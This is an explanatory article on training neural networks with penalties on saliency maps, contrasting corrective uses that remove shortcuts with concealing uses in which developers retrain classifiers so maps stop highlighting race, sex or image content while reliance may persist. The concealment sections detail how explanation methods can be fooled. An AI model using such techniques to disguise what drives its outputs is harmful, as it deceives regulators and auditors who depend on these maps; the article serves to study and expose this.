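# Training against explanations: when a gradient penalty changes a model and when it changes only the saliency map

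## What is the difference between what a model relies on and what its saliency map shows?

A saliency map is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input matters for a model's prediction. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels, and for a loan application, there is one score per field. Developers use these maps because a neural network computes its answer from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and people can learn very little from reading them.

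Some developers also train against the map. They add an explanation penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They compute this penalty from the model's own explanation, so that training lowers certain scores. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one to stop networks from relying on misleading features, which makes it a corrective penalty. Other researchers have since shown that a penalty of nearly the same form can change the map but leave the model's decisions as they were, which makes it a concealing penalty. Both kinds remove the unwanted highlights from the map.

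Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained an income classifier on the Adult data set, US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its saliency map gave high scores to race and sex. They then retrained the network with a penalty on those scores. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, and the map stopped highlighting race and sex.

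Now suppose a regulator receives only the retrained network and its map. The network may no longer use race or sex, or it may use them exactly as before, with retraining having changed only the quantities that go into the map. The steady accuracy doesn't show which happened, because a network can drop one feature, pick up another that carries the same information, and score just as well. The regulator can conclude only that one saliency method gives low scores to race and sex on this network. To learn more, someone has to change the race or sex on a record and see whether the prediction changes. Heo and colleagues report no such test for their income model.

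### Reliance

That test gives the definition of reliance: how much a model's output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. For a model $f$ and a feature $S$ (one column of a table, or a group of pixels),

$$R_S(f) = \text{average of } \left| f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}) \right|$$

where the average runs over many inputs $x$. If the income model gives a man a 0.70 probability of a high income, and gives 0.55 to the same record with the sex switched, that record contributes 0.15. A model with $R_S(f) = 0$ returns the same output whatever value $S$ takes, at least for the replacements that someone tried.

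An intervention test changes an input and checks whether the prediction changes. *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation* (2020) cites an earlier test on the Adult data, in which flipping a protected attribute changed the prediction 11% of the time. In *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances* (2021), a constraint held the importance of race at zero while a very small network trained on the same data. A counterfactual measure then came out at 0, meaning that race no longer affected the predictions. So a penalty on explanations can change what a model relies on, as well as what its explanations show.

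The size of $R_S$ depends on the replacement. For sex in the Adult data, the replacement is obvious, but for a patch of an image, we could black it out, blur it, or paste in the same patch from another picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that altered images can look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them.

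A model can also be unfair with respect to a feature it does not rely on. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained an Adult income classifier to suppress the influence of sex, and its output no longer depended on sex at all. Yet the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test records, and the gap between the sexes in the rate of favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The retrained model had switched to marital status and relationship, which are proxy features for sex, meaning that they carry much of the same information and can replace it. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a toy model of five people that ignores age entirely but still gives the good outcome to every deserving older person and to no deserving young one. A trustworthy saliency map could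 show a regulator which inputs a model uses, but the regulator would still have to examine the model's outcomes to judge whether they are fair.

### Slope at a point, change over a distance

Many saliency maps start from the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value, evaluated at a single input. This local slope gives the rate at which the output would change if a pixel or a field changed by a tiny amount. Computing it for every pixel takes only one backward pass through the network, whereas measuring reliance takes a new run of the network for every replacement.

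But a slope at a point and a change over a distance are different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ its slope is 0. Moving $x$ from 2 to 0 nevertheless changes the output by 1, the whole height of the function.

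Suppose $x$ encodes an attribute as 0 for one group of people and 2 for the other. A gradient map would show a slope of 1 for everyone in the group coded 0 and a slope of 0 for everyone in the group coded 2, even though switching the code changes the output by 1 for both groups.

The gradient can also be large when the input barely affects the output. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of 10 at $x = 0$, but its output never varies by more than 0.02. Gradients in real networks show some of this rapid fluctuation. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient for one pixel along a short path between two images that no human could tell apart, and found that it fluctuated strongly.

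Calculus links the two quantities. The change in a function's value between two points is the integral of its slope along a path between them, so the slopes at the end points alone don't determine the change.

### The saliency methods

Six methods appear often in the literature on explanation penalties, and they differ mainly in where they take the gradient and how they use it.

The **plain gradient** method uses the input gradient as the saliency map. Later papers usually cite *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for the use of this method on image classifiers.

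**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) points out that this estimate is exact for a linear model. One drawback is that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark on the map.

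**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$. The score for input value $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about that number.

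**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its heatmap from an image network's last convolutional layer instead of from the pixels. This layer holds many small grids of numbers, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds up the grids weighted by those averages, and drops the negative values from the sum. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks.

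**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output score and redistributes it backward one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic version, which divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. LRP produced the map in the income example.

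Some of these methods give different scores on the one-variable function. At $x = 2$, the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.4, a fifth of the distance from 0 to 2, gives only about 0.006, because fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred lands on the sloping part. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 returns 1, the true change, because it samples the stretch where the function rises. But the score depends on the baseline, and with $x' = 1$ it is 0.

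### Data sets with a known shortcut

On real data, nobody knows for certain which features a network should use or which it does use. Researchers therefore build data sets with a planted shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but should not be used by the model. The usual real-life example of a shortcut is a hospital tag on an X-ray, which predicts disease if one hospital treats sicker patients. The core feature is the one the model should use, which in this example is the patient's lungs.

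Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images the shade of the patch is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so the patch is white (255) for a 0 and nearly black (30) for a 9. A network can therefore get the training labels right by using either the digit or the patch. In the test images the shade is random, so the patch no longer helps. An ordinary network's accuracy drops to 55% on these images, compared with 96% on the normal MNIST test.

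An average like this combines images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer with images where it happens to give the right one. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by measuring accuracy only on the group where the model does worst, which is often the group where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The difference in accuracy between images where the patch agrees with the digit and images where it misleads measures how much a network relies on the patch. Suppose a network follows the patch on a fraction $p$ of images and reads the digit on the rest, with accuracy $a$. It is right on a share $p + (1 - p)a$ of the agreeing images and $(1 - p)a$ of the misleading ones, so the difference is exactly $p$. With $a = 0.96$ and $p = 0.5$, the network scores 98% on the agreeing images and 48% on the misleading ones. If only one test image in twenty had a misleading patch, average accuracy would still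 be above 95%, even though the network followed the grey patch on half of the images.

Worst-group accuracy can also be low because the network is bad at reading digits (a small $a$), so interpreting it requires a comparison with the other group or with a network that never saw the patches. It measures reliance on the shortcut best when the groups differ only in the shortcut. The random shades in Decoy MNIST guarantee this, but in X-ray data, patients from the two hospitals may also differ in age, illness and the machine that took the picture.

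Whether a model appears to rely on a feature depends on the measure. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance" as the model's expected loss after scrambling a feature across the data, divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means that scrambling does not change the expected loss. On the Decoy MNIST test set, reliance on the patch is about 1 for every network, including one that uses only the patch, because the test patches are already random and scrambling them again changes nothing on average. On the training set, the same network would get a very high value. $R_S$ avoids this problem by measuring changes in the output instead of the loss. If the patch on one test image is swapped, a network that follows the patch changes its answer.

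### Four possible outcomes

Retraining with an explanation penalty can change the saliency map, the reliance, both or neither.

| | Reliance changed | Reliance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Saliency map changed** | **Correction.** The map no longer highlights the shortcut, and changing the shortcut no longer moves the output. | **Concealment.** The map no longer highlights the shortcut, but changing the shortcut moves the output as before. |
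| **Saliency map unchanged** | **Unseen change.** The model uses the shortcut more or less than before, and the map doesn't register it. | **No effect.** The penalty was too weak, or training ignored it. |

It is easy to change what a model relies on without changing its saliency map at a given input. For example, if we replace the one-variable function above with the constant 1, the output and slope at $x = 2$ stay the same, but reliance on $x$ falls from 1 to 0.

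The argument over explanation penalties is about two cells of the table, correction and concealment. In both, the penalty term is small and the map looks clean, so a developer or a regulator cannot use either the training loss or the map to determine which of the two they have. Reliance also comes in degrees, which the table doesn't show. A penalty might remove the shortcut from the map completely but reduce the model's reliance on it by only a third.

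## How does a penalty on input gradients teach a model to ignore a shortcut?

In the Decoy MNIST training images, the digit and the grey patch both predict the label, so the labels don't favor a network that uses one over the other. Ross and colleagues annotated the inputs with a mask marking the parts the network should ignore, in this case the patch, and added a penalty to the training loss for input gradients inside the mask. A network that uses the digit and one that uses the patch may fit the labels about equally well, but the one that uses the patch will usually have larger gradients inside the mask, and so a higher total loss.

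### The loss

For $N$ training examples with $D$ input values each, and $K$ classes, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

with

$$g_{nd} = \frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}, \qquad s_n = \log \hat y_{n1} + \dots + \log \hat y_{nK}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An example adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

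The second term is the explanation penalty. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should ignore input value $d$ of example $n$, and 0 otherwise. On Decoy MNIST, the mask is 1 for the 16 pixels of the patch and 0 for the other 768. For each masked pixel, the penalty adds the square of $g_{nd}$, the slope of the summed log probabilities $s_n$ with respect to that pixel. Unmasked pixels add nothing, however steep their slopes.

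The third term is weight decay, a standard addition that keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small and plays no special part in the argument. Ross and colleagues set its coefficient $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

They could instead have rewarded large gradients on the core feature. But those gradients should be small wherever the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere. They also decided against deleting the masked pixels, because human annotators make mistakes, and a network trained with a penalty can still use a wrongly masked pixel if it helps enough in predicting the labels. Another option was to alter the masked pixels during training and require the same answer, but then someone has to decide what to put in their place. Penalizing the gradient avoids that decision but covers only infinitesimally small changes.

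Each example has its own mask, so the same pixel can be irrelevant in one image and important in another. An example without annotations gets a mask of all zeros, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

### The gradient of a gradient

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training requires the derivative of a derivative. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) introduced the method for computing it, double backpropagation, in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. They wanted small changes in an input not to change a network's output, so they penalized the whole input gradient, without a mask. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, points out that the 2017 loss becomes almost the same as theirs if the mask covers the whole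 input and the penalty keeps only the log probability of the correct class.

Each training step has three passes. A forward pass computes the network's outputs. A first backward pass computes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the input, and the software records every operation in that pass. The penalty is the sum of the squared masked entries of this gradient. A second backward pass then runs from the total loss through all the recorded operations to the weights.

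We can follow the effect on the weights in a network with one hidden neuron. Let the class score be

$$z = a\,\text{ReLU}(w_c c + w_s s + b)$$

where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the shortcut, and suppose the neuron is active, meaning that the sum inside the ReLU is positive. The slope with respect to the shortcut is $a w_s$. If we penalize the square of this slope, the derivatives of the penalty are

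$$\frac{\partial (a w_s)^2}{\partial w_s} = 2a^2 w_s, \qquad \frac{\partial (a w_s)^2}{\partial a} = 2a w_s^2$$

and the derivatives with respect to $w_c$ and $b$ are zero. With $a = 2$ and $w_s = 0.5$, they come to 4 and 1. A descent step of size 0.01 lowers $w_s$ from 0.5 to 0.46 and $a$ from 2 to 1.99. So the shortcut's own weight falls by 8%, while the weight that it shares with the core feature falls by only 0.5%, which the cross-entropy can make up by raising $w_c$. After many such steps, the network has lost its connection to the shortcut and kept the one to the core feature. If the neuron is inactive on an example, however, the slope there is already zero and the penalty changes nothing.

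In a deeper ReLU network, the slope is a sum of products of weights, with one product for each active path from the input to the output. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the whole computation as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep. By Etmann's count, each step for a network with $L$ layers takes $5L - 2$ of the computationally intensive layer operations, compared with $2L - 1$ without a penalty. The networks in the 2017 experiments had three layers of weights, so a step took 13 of these operations instead of 5.

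That still takes much less computation than explanation methods that alter the input many times. Ross and colleagues timed LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on many altered copies of one input. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per Decoy MNIST image, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, the 60,000 MNIST training images would take more than 25 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with input gradients. Training has to repeat the calculation on every pass through the data.

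### Why log probabilities?

A saliency map often shows the gradient of the predicted probability, but the penalty uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why.

Let $z$ be the logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the probability of the first class and $1 - p$ that of the second. Write $z'$ for the slope of the logit with respect to one masked pixel. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the slope of the probability is

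$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,z'$$

For the summed log probabilities, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-p)z' - p z' = (1-2p)\,z'$$

Both contain $z'$, the network's actual sensitivity to the pixel, but they multiply it by different factors.

| Logit $z$ | Probability $p$ | Slope of probability | Slope of summed log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
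| 0 | 0.5 | $0.25\,z'$ | $0$ |
| 1 | 0.731 | $0.197\,z'$ | $-0.462\,z'$ |
| 5 | 0.9933 | $0.0066\,z'$ | $-0.987\,z'$ |
| 10 | 0.99995 | $0.00005\,z'$ | $-0.9999\,z'$ |

At $z = 5$, the network is 99.3% confident, and the slope of the probability is only 0.0066 times $z'$. The slope of the summed log probabilities is about 148 times larger, so the penalty, which squares the slope, is about 22,000 times larger.

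This matters because training already rewards confidence. Suppose a network doubles all its logits, so that $z$ goes from 5 to 10 and $z'$ also doubles. The network still uses the masked pixel in the same proportion, but the slope of its probability falls by a factor of about 73, so a penalty on that slope would nearly vanish. The slope of the summed log probabilities roughly doubles, so a penalty on it would rise about fourfold.

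But the table also shows that the 2017 penalty is zero at $z = 0$, where the network is undecided, because the summed log probabilities have a slope of zero there whatever the value of $z'$. A small contribution from the shortcut could most easily change the answer on these examples.

The experiments only partly support the argument about confidence. Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the log probability of the predicted class alone. In the two-class case, its slope is $(1-p)z'$, which shrinks with confidence almost as fast as the slope of the probability. They found that penalizing the sum was slightly more stable, but otherwise the two versions did about equally well.

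### Setting the strength

Developers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut, since a network that uses the shortcut will score very well on them. Developers might well end up choosing a penalty of zero.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty weight $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. A tenfold mismatch made little difference to test accuracy. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing.

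This is a rule of thumb. They could check it because they had test sets without the shortcut, and accuracy on those sets was highest in the region where the two terms matched. A developer with a real data set often has no such test set.

### The 2017 experiments

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons. Ross and colleagues tested the masks on three data sets, each built so that two rules fit the training labels.

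Toy Color consists of 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify the images using either the corners or the top row. Without a penalty, it learned the corner rule on every random restart. When masks marked the corners for the penalty, it switched to the top row. This took masks on roughly 1,000 images, about 5% of the data, or on 50 images if every training batch included annotated examples. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

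One test of whether the rule had changed counted how many of the largest input gradients lay in the corners and how many in the top row, across 1,000 test images. But the penalty acts on input gradients, so this count alone can't distinguish a network that has stopped using the corners from one that still uses them but has small gradients there. A further experiment gives indirect evidence about behaviour. When the masks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. When the masks covered the corners, accuracy with small training sets was worse than with no masks at all. We would expect this drop if the network had to learn the top-row rule, which is probably harder because three pixels can differ in 24 ways and four corners can match in only 4.

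**Iris-Cancer** is a table of 100 rows, each joining four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. The flower's species matches the tumour's class, so the flower measurements are a shortcut. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, an ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% when the test rows lacked the flower measurements. When a mask applied the gradient penalty to those four columns during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them.

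Decoy MNIST gave the largest effect. The ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. Training with masks over the patches raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as on normal MNIST. Assuming a network that follows a random patch is right one time in ten, the ordinary network followed the patch on a little under half of the test images, and the network trained with masks did so on almost none.

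On these last two data sets, the penalty reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut by enough to restore the lost accuracy. The evidence for this is much better than a clean saliency map, because removing the flower measurements and randomizing the patch are both intervention tests. But the conditions were favourable, with masks that marked the shortcut exactly and covered every training example. In later work on photographs, the same penalty sometimes failed.

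### Searching for other rules without masks

Often nobody knows what to mask. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the masks automatically:

1. Train a network with no mask.
2. On every training example, mask the input values whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one. They often used 0.67, which tended to select 2% to 5% of the values.
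3. Train a new network from the start with that mask.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

A domain expert can then look at the resulting networks and choose the one with the best reasons.

On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if the data contain only two good rules. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the baseline accuracy even though the procedure used no information about the patch, but in the last round some networks used the patch again. The later Iris-Cancer networks did worse on the training data and better on test data that lacked flower measurements. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from round to round. Training accuracy mostly stayed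 high, but test accuracy was unstable.

These results show that real data are often redundant, so several networks can reach similar accuracy while using different features. This redundancy means that a network penalized for using one feature can still fit the labels with others. But the replacement may not be the core feature. After Begley and colleagues retrained the income classifier, it stopped relying on sex and relied on marital status instead.

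The procedure can also miss rules. Ross gives the example of points in a plane, with one class in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone would separate the classes, but the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both coordinates then go into the mask, and the second network has no other input to use. Ross instead trained two networks at the same time and penalized the similarity between their input gradients, and each network learned to use a different coordinate.

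### The condition behind the method

Ross and colleagues started from the premise that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining the explanations to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too.

The condition holds for a linear model. If the score is $w_c c + w_s s + b$, the slope with respect to the shortcut is $w_s$ everywhere, and changing the shortcut by $\Delta$ changes the score by exactly $w_s \Delta$, so the slope is zero only when the model doesn't rely on the shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for linear models with fixed inputs. Penalties on the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are all zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on the unwanted feature. If some model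 fits the task as well as possible without that feature, a penalty of any positive strength selects such a model.

A neural network is not linear, so its output can change a lot between training examples even if its slopes at those examples are small. Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as necessarily faithful to the model, but list as a limitation that the gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. Both are true if "faithful" refers to the immediate neighbourhood of an input. The premise requires more than this local faithfulness, because a shortcut such as the grey patch changes a lot from one image to the next.

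In the 2018 thesis, Ross concluded from the experiments that the penalty really changes why a model makes its predictions. The accuracy tests justify this conclusion for Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST, but the general claim about the method still depends on the condition, which some later descriptions leave out. For example, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the loss as preventing the model from focusing on the masked region.

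### Penalties on other explanations

The same idea works with any differentiable explanation. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) writes the general loss as the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times an explanation error, which measures the distance between the model's explanation and a target that the user supplies. The 2017 penalty is the case where the explanation is the input gradient and the target is zero inside the mask. The paper assumes a "truthful explanation method" and warns that wrong or biased targets will produce a wrong or biased model.

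One variant of the penalty uses **contextual decomposition**, which splits the class score into a part $\beta$ from a chosen group of input values and a part $\gamma$ from everything else, carrying the split forward through the network one layer at a time. The penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and its target. For example, in a set of skin lesion photographs, about half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch, so the target for the patch is zero.

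Contextual decomposition is calculated in a forward pass, so training with it needs no second backward pass and only a little extra memory, whereas gradient penalties more than double the memory. To run the 2017 penalty on the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues had to limit training to 16 images at a time, and it did worse there than no penalty. Contextual decomposition can also score combinations of pixels. For a version of MNIST in which colour is the shortcut, they set the importance of each individual pixel to zero, so that the network could use only combinations of pixels, and therefore shape.

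**GradMask** came from medical imaging. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, had outlines of the tumours, so they penalized gradients everywhere outside the outline. The mask therefore covers anything that isn't tumour, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) gives the penalty for two classes as

$$\lambda\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0 - \hat y_1|}{\partial x}\cdot(1 - x_{\text{seg}})\right\rVert_2$$

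where $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The difference between the two outputs measures how strongly the network prefers one class, so the penalty reduces the influence of outside pixels on that preference. Simpson and colleagues report that test accuracy improved by 1% to 3%. A gain of that size is useful, but it could come from a general reduction in overfitting, and it doesn't tell us how much the network still relied on pixels outside the tumour.

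Another variant penalizes **influence functions**, which estimate how a small change to a training example would change the trained model. The penalty then covers the masked region's effect on both what the model learns and what it outputs for a given input.

In a recent variant, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire apply the penalty inside the network, because a single pixel rarely means anything by itself. They look for a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a water background, and penalize the slope of the output along that direction. This method uses a small set of images with and without the concept instead of a mask on every training image.

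They tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They found the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Each bird in the test set also appeared on both backgrounds, so the test changed the shortcut while keeping the bird the same. When they trained the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the last layer, depending on the explanation method. They had to recompute the background direction every 100 training steps, because when it was fixed, training shifted the background information to a different direction.

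## How does the same kind of penalty produce a misleading saliency map?

The penalties described so far came from researchers who wanted a network to stop using some feature. Written as a formula, the general loss from the previous section is

$$L(f) = \text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot D\big(E_f(x),\,T(x)\big)$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $E_f(x)$ is the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, $T(x)$ is a target explanation that the developer supplies, $D$ is a distance between the two, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) allows any penalty function in place of the distance, which also covers losses that push an explanation away from something.

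A developer who wants to hide a model's use of a feature can minimize the same loss. The loss is computed from the model's predictions and explanations at the training examples and doesn't directly measure reliance on the feature, so a network that uses the feature can get the same loss as one that ignores it.

From the outside, a penalty that corrects a model can look very much like one that conceals what the model does. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a network to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Without a penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. When they added a penalty on the squared integrated gradients score of each word that names an identity, the probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144.

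They also used the penalty to further train a classifier that they had already trained, and its accuracy stayed at 95.5%. In an intervention test, they filled template sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" with different identity words. A measure of how much the false positive rate varied between the words fell from 2.77 to 0.00, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.19. The classifier therefore actually relied less on the identity words, at least in short template sentences.

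### Maps that highlight the edge of the picture

Heo and colleagues also started from trained networks and continued training with a penalty on the map. They used three standard image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried four penalties. The first, called location fooling, pushes the map towards high scores in a frame around the edge of the picture and zero in the middle, whatever the picture shows. The second lowers the scores of the pixels that the original network's map ranked highest, and the third moves the map's centre of mass away from its original position. The fourth swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a composite picture of an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" highlights the fire truck.

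With four penalties, three networks, and either LRP or Grad-CAM as the explanation, they produced 24 manipulated networks. They report losses of about 2 percentage points in top-1 accuracy and 1 point in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The worst case was a ResNet50 that lost 3.1 and 1.6 points. These losses are small, but a developer who compared the networks on the 50,000 validation images would notice the larger ones.

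To measure how well the manipulation worked, Heo and colleagues counted the images on which the map came within a set threshold of the goal. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at the maps, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement. When they tested the first three penalties with the same saliency method they had penalized, the success rate on 10,000 validation images ranged from 26.6% to 99.9% and was below 50% in only one case. Swapping the maps of two classes was less reliable. With LRP it worked on about 95% of the composite test images for VGG19, but for DenseNet121 it worked on at most 4% with either method.

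The effect on other saliency methods was uneven. These are the success rates for location fooling:

| Network | Method in the penalty | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Plain gradient fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
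| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

The LRP and plain gradient maps in this comparison come from a late layer of each network, as Grad-CAM maps do. A penalty on LRP usually changed the plain gradient map too, while a penalty on Grad-CAM left LRP almost untouched. Oddly, on DenseNet121 the penalty on LRP fooled the plain gradient far more often than it fooled LRP itself. Heo and colleagues suggest that the manipulation carries over because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry.

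SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Getting a convincing false map from VGG19 meant losing around 10% of top-5 accuracy. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the input, so the network needs misleading gradients throughout that neighbourhood, not just at one point.

### The income example

On the Adult census data, the target saliency was zero for race and sex. A developer who wanted the network to stop using them would set the same target, and Ross and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that constraints on explanations might serve fairness. Heo and colleagues present the example as the work of a lazy developer who uses the new map to disguise a bias instead of fixing it.

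That description is right only if the retrained network still uses race and sex. Neither the paper nor its five appendices test this, whether by changing race or sex on a record or by training a network without those two columns. For ImageNet, the paper does check whether a manipulated network still used the same pixels, and concludes that it largely did.

The income example may or may not be a case of concealment. The steady accuracy doesn't show that Heo and colleagues' network still used sex, because when Begley and colleagues retrained a network on the same data, it stopped using sex and kept its test accuracy. But they penalized the change in the output when a record's sex was switched, not a saliency score, so their result doesn't show what happened inside Heo and colleagues' network.

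### Penalizing the gradient of one feature

Dimanov and colleagues took trained networks for four data sets (Adult, German credit records, bank marketing records, and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending) and continued training them with a penalty on a single sensitive feature, such as age or race. The penalty was the average size of the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that feature.

For every correctly classified example, this gradient is the same size as the gradient of the log probability of the predicted class, which Ross and colleagues tried using in an alternative corrective penalty. The two penalties differ in their purpose and in whether they square the gradient.

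The feature's importance fell under all six explanation methods that Dimanov and colleagues tested: plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), LIME, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. For each person, they ranked the columns by importance, with higher numbers for less important columns. On the Adult data, retraining moved gender's average rank from between 3.9 and 6.6, depending on the method, to between 10.6 and 12.6, close to the bottom. Before retraining, integrated gradients placed gender in what the researchers call the top five for about 4,500 people. Afterward, it did so for about five people.

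Accuracy on test data fell by 2.2 to 3.2 points on three of the data sets and by 4.2 to 5.8 points on the German credit data. A larger share of the test predictions, between 7% and 19%, differed from the original network's. For COMPAS with sex as the target, 18.4% of predictions changed while accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Since there are only two possible predictions, each change either corrects an error or creates one, so predictions went from right to wrong for about 10.6% of people and from wrong to right for 7.8%.

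Dimanov and colleagues argue that the modified networks still used the sensitive feature. The modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant, which couldn't use it. The extra accuracy presumably came from the feature.

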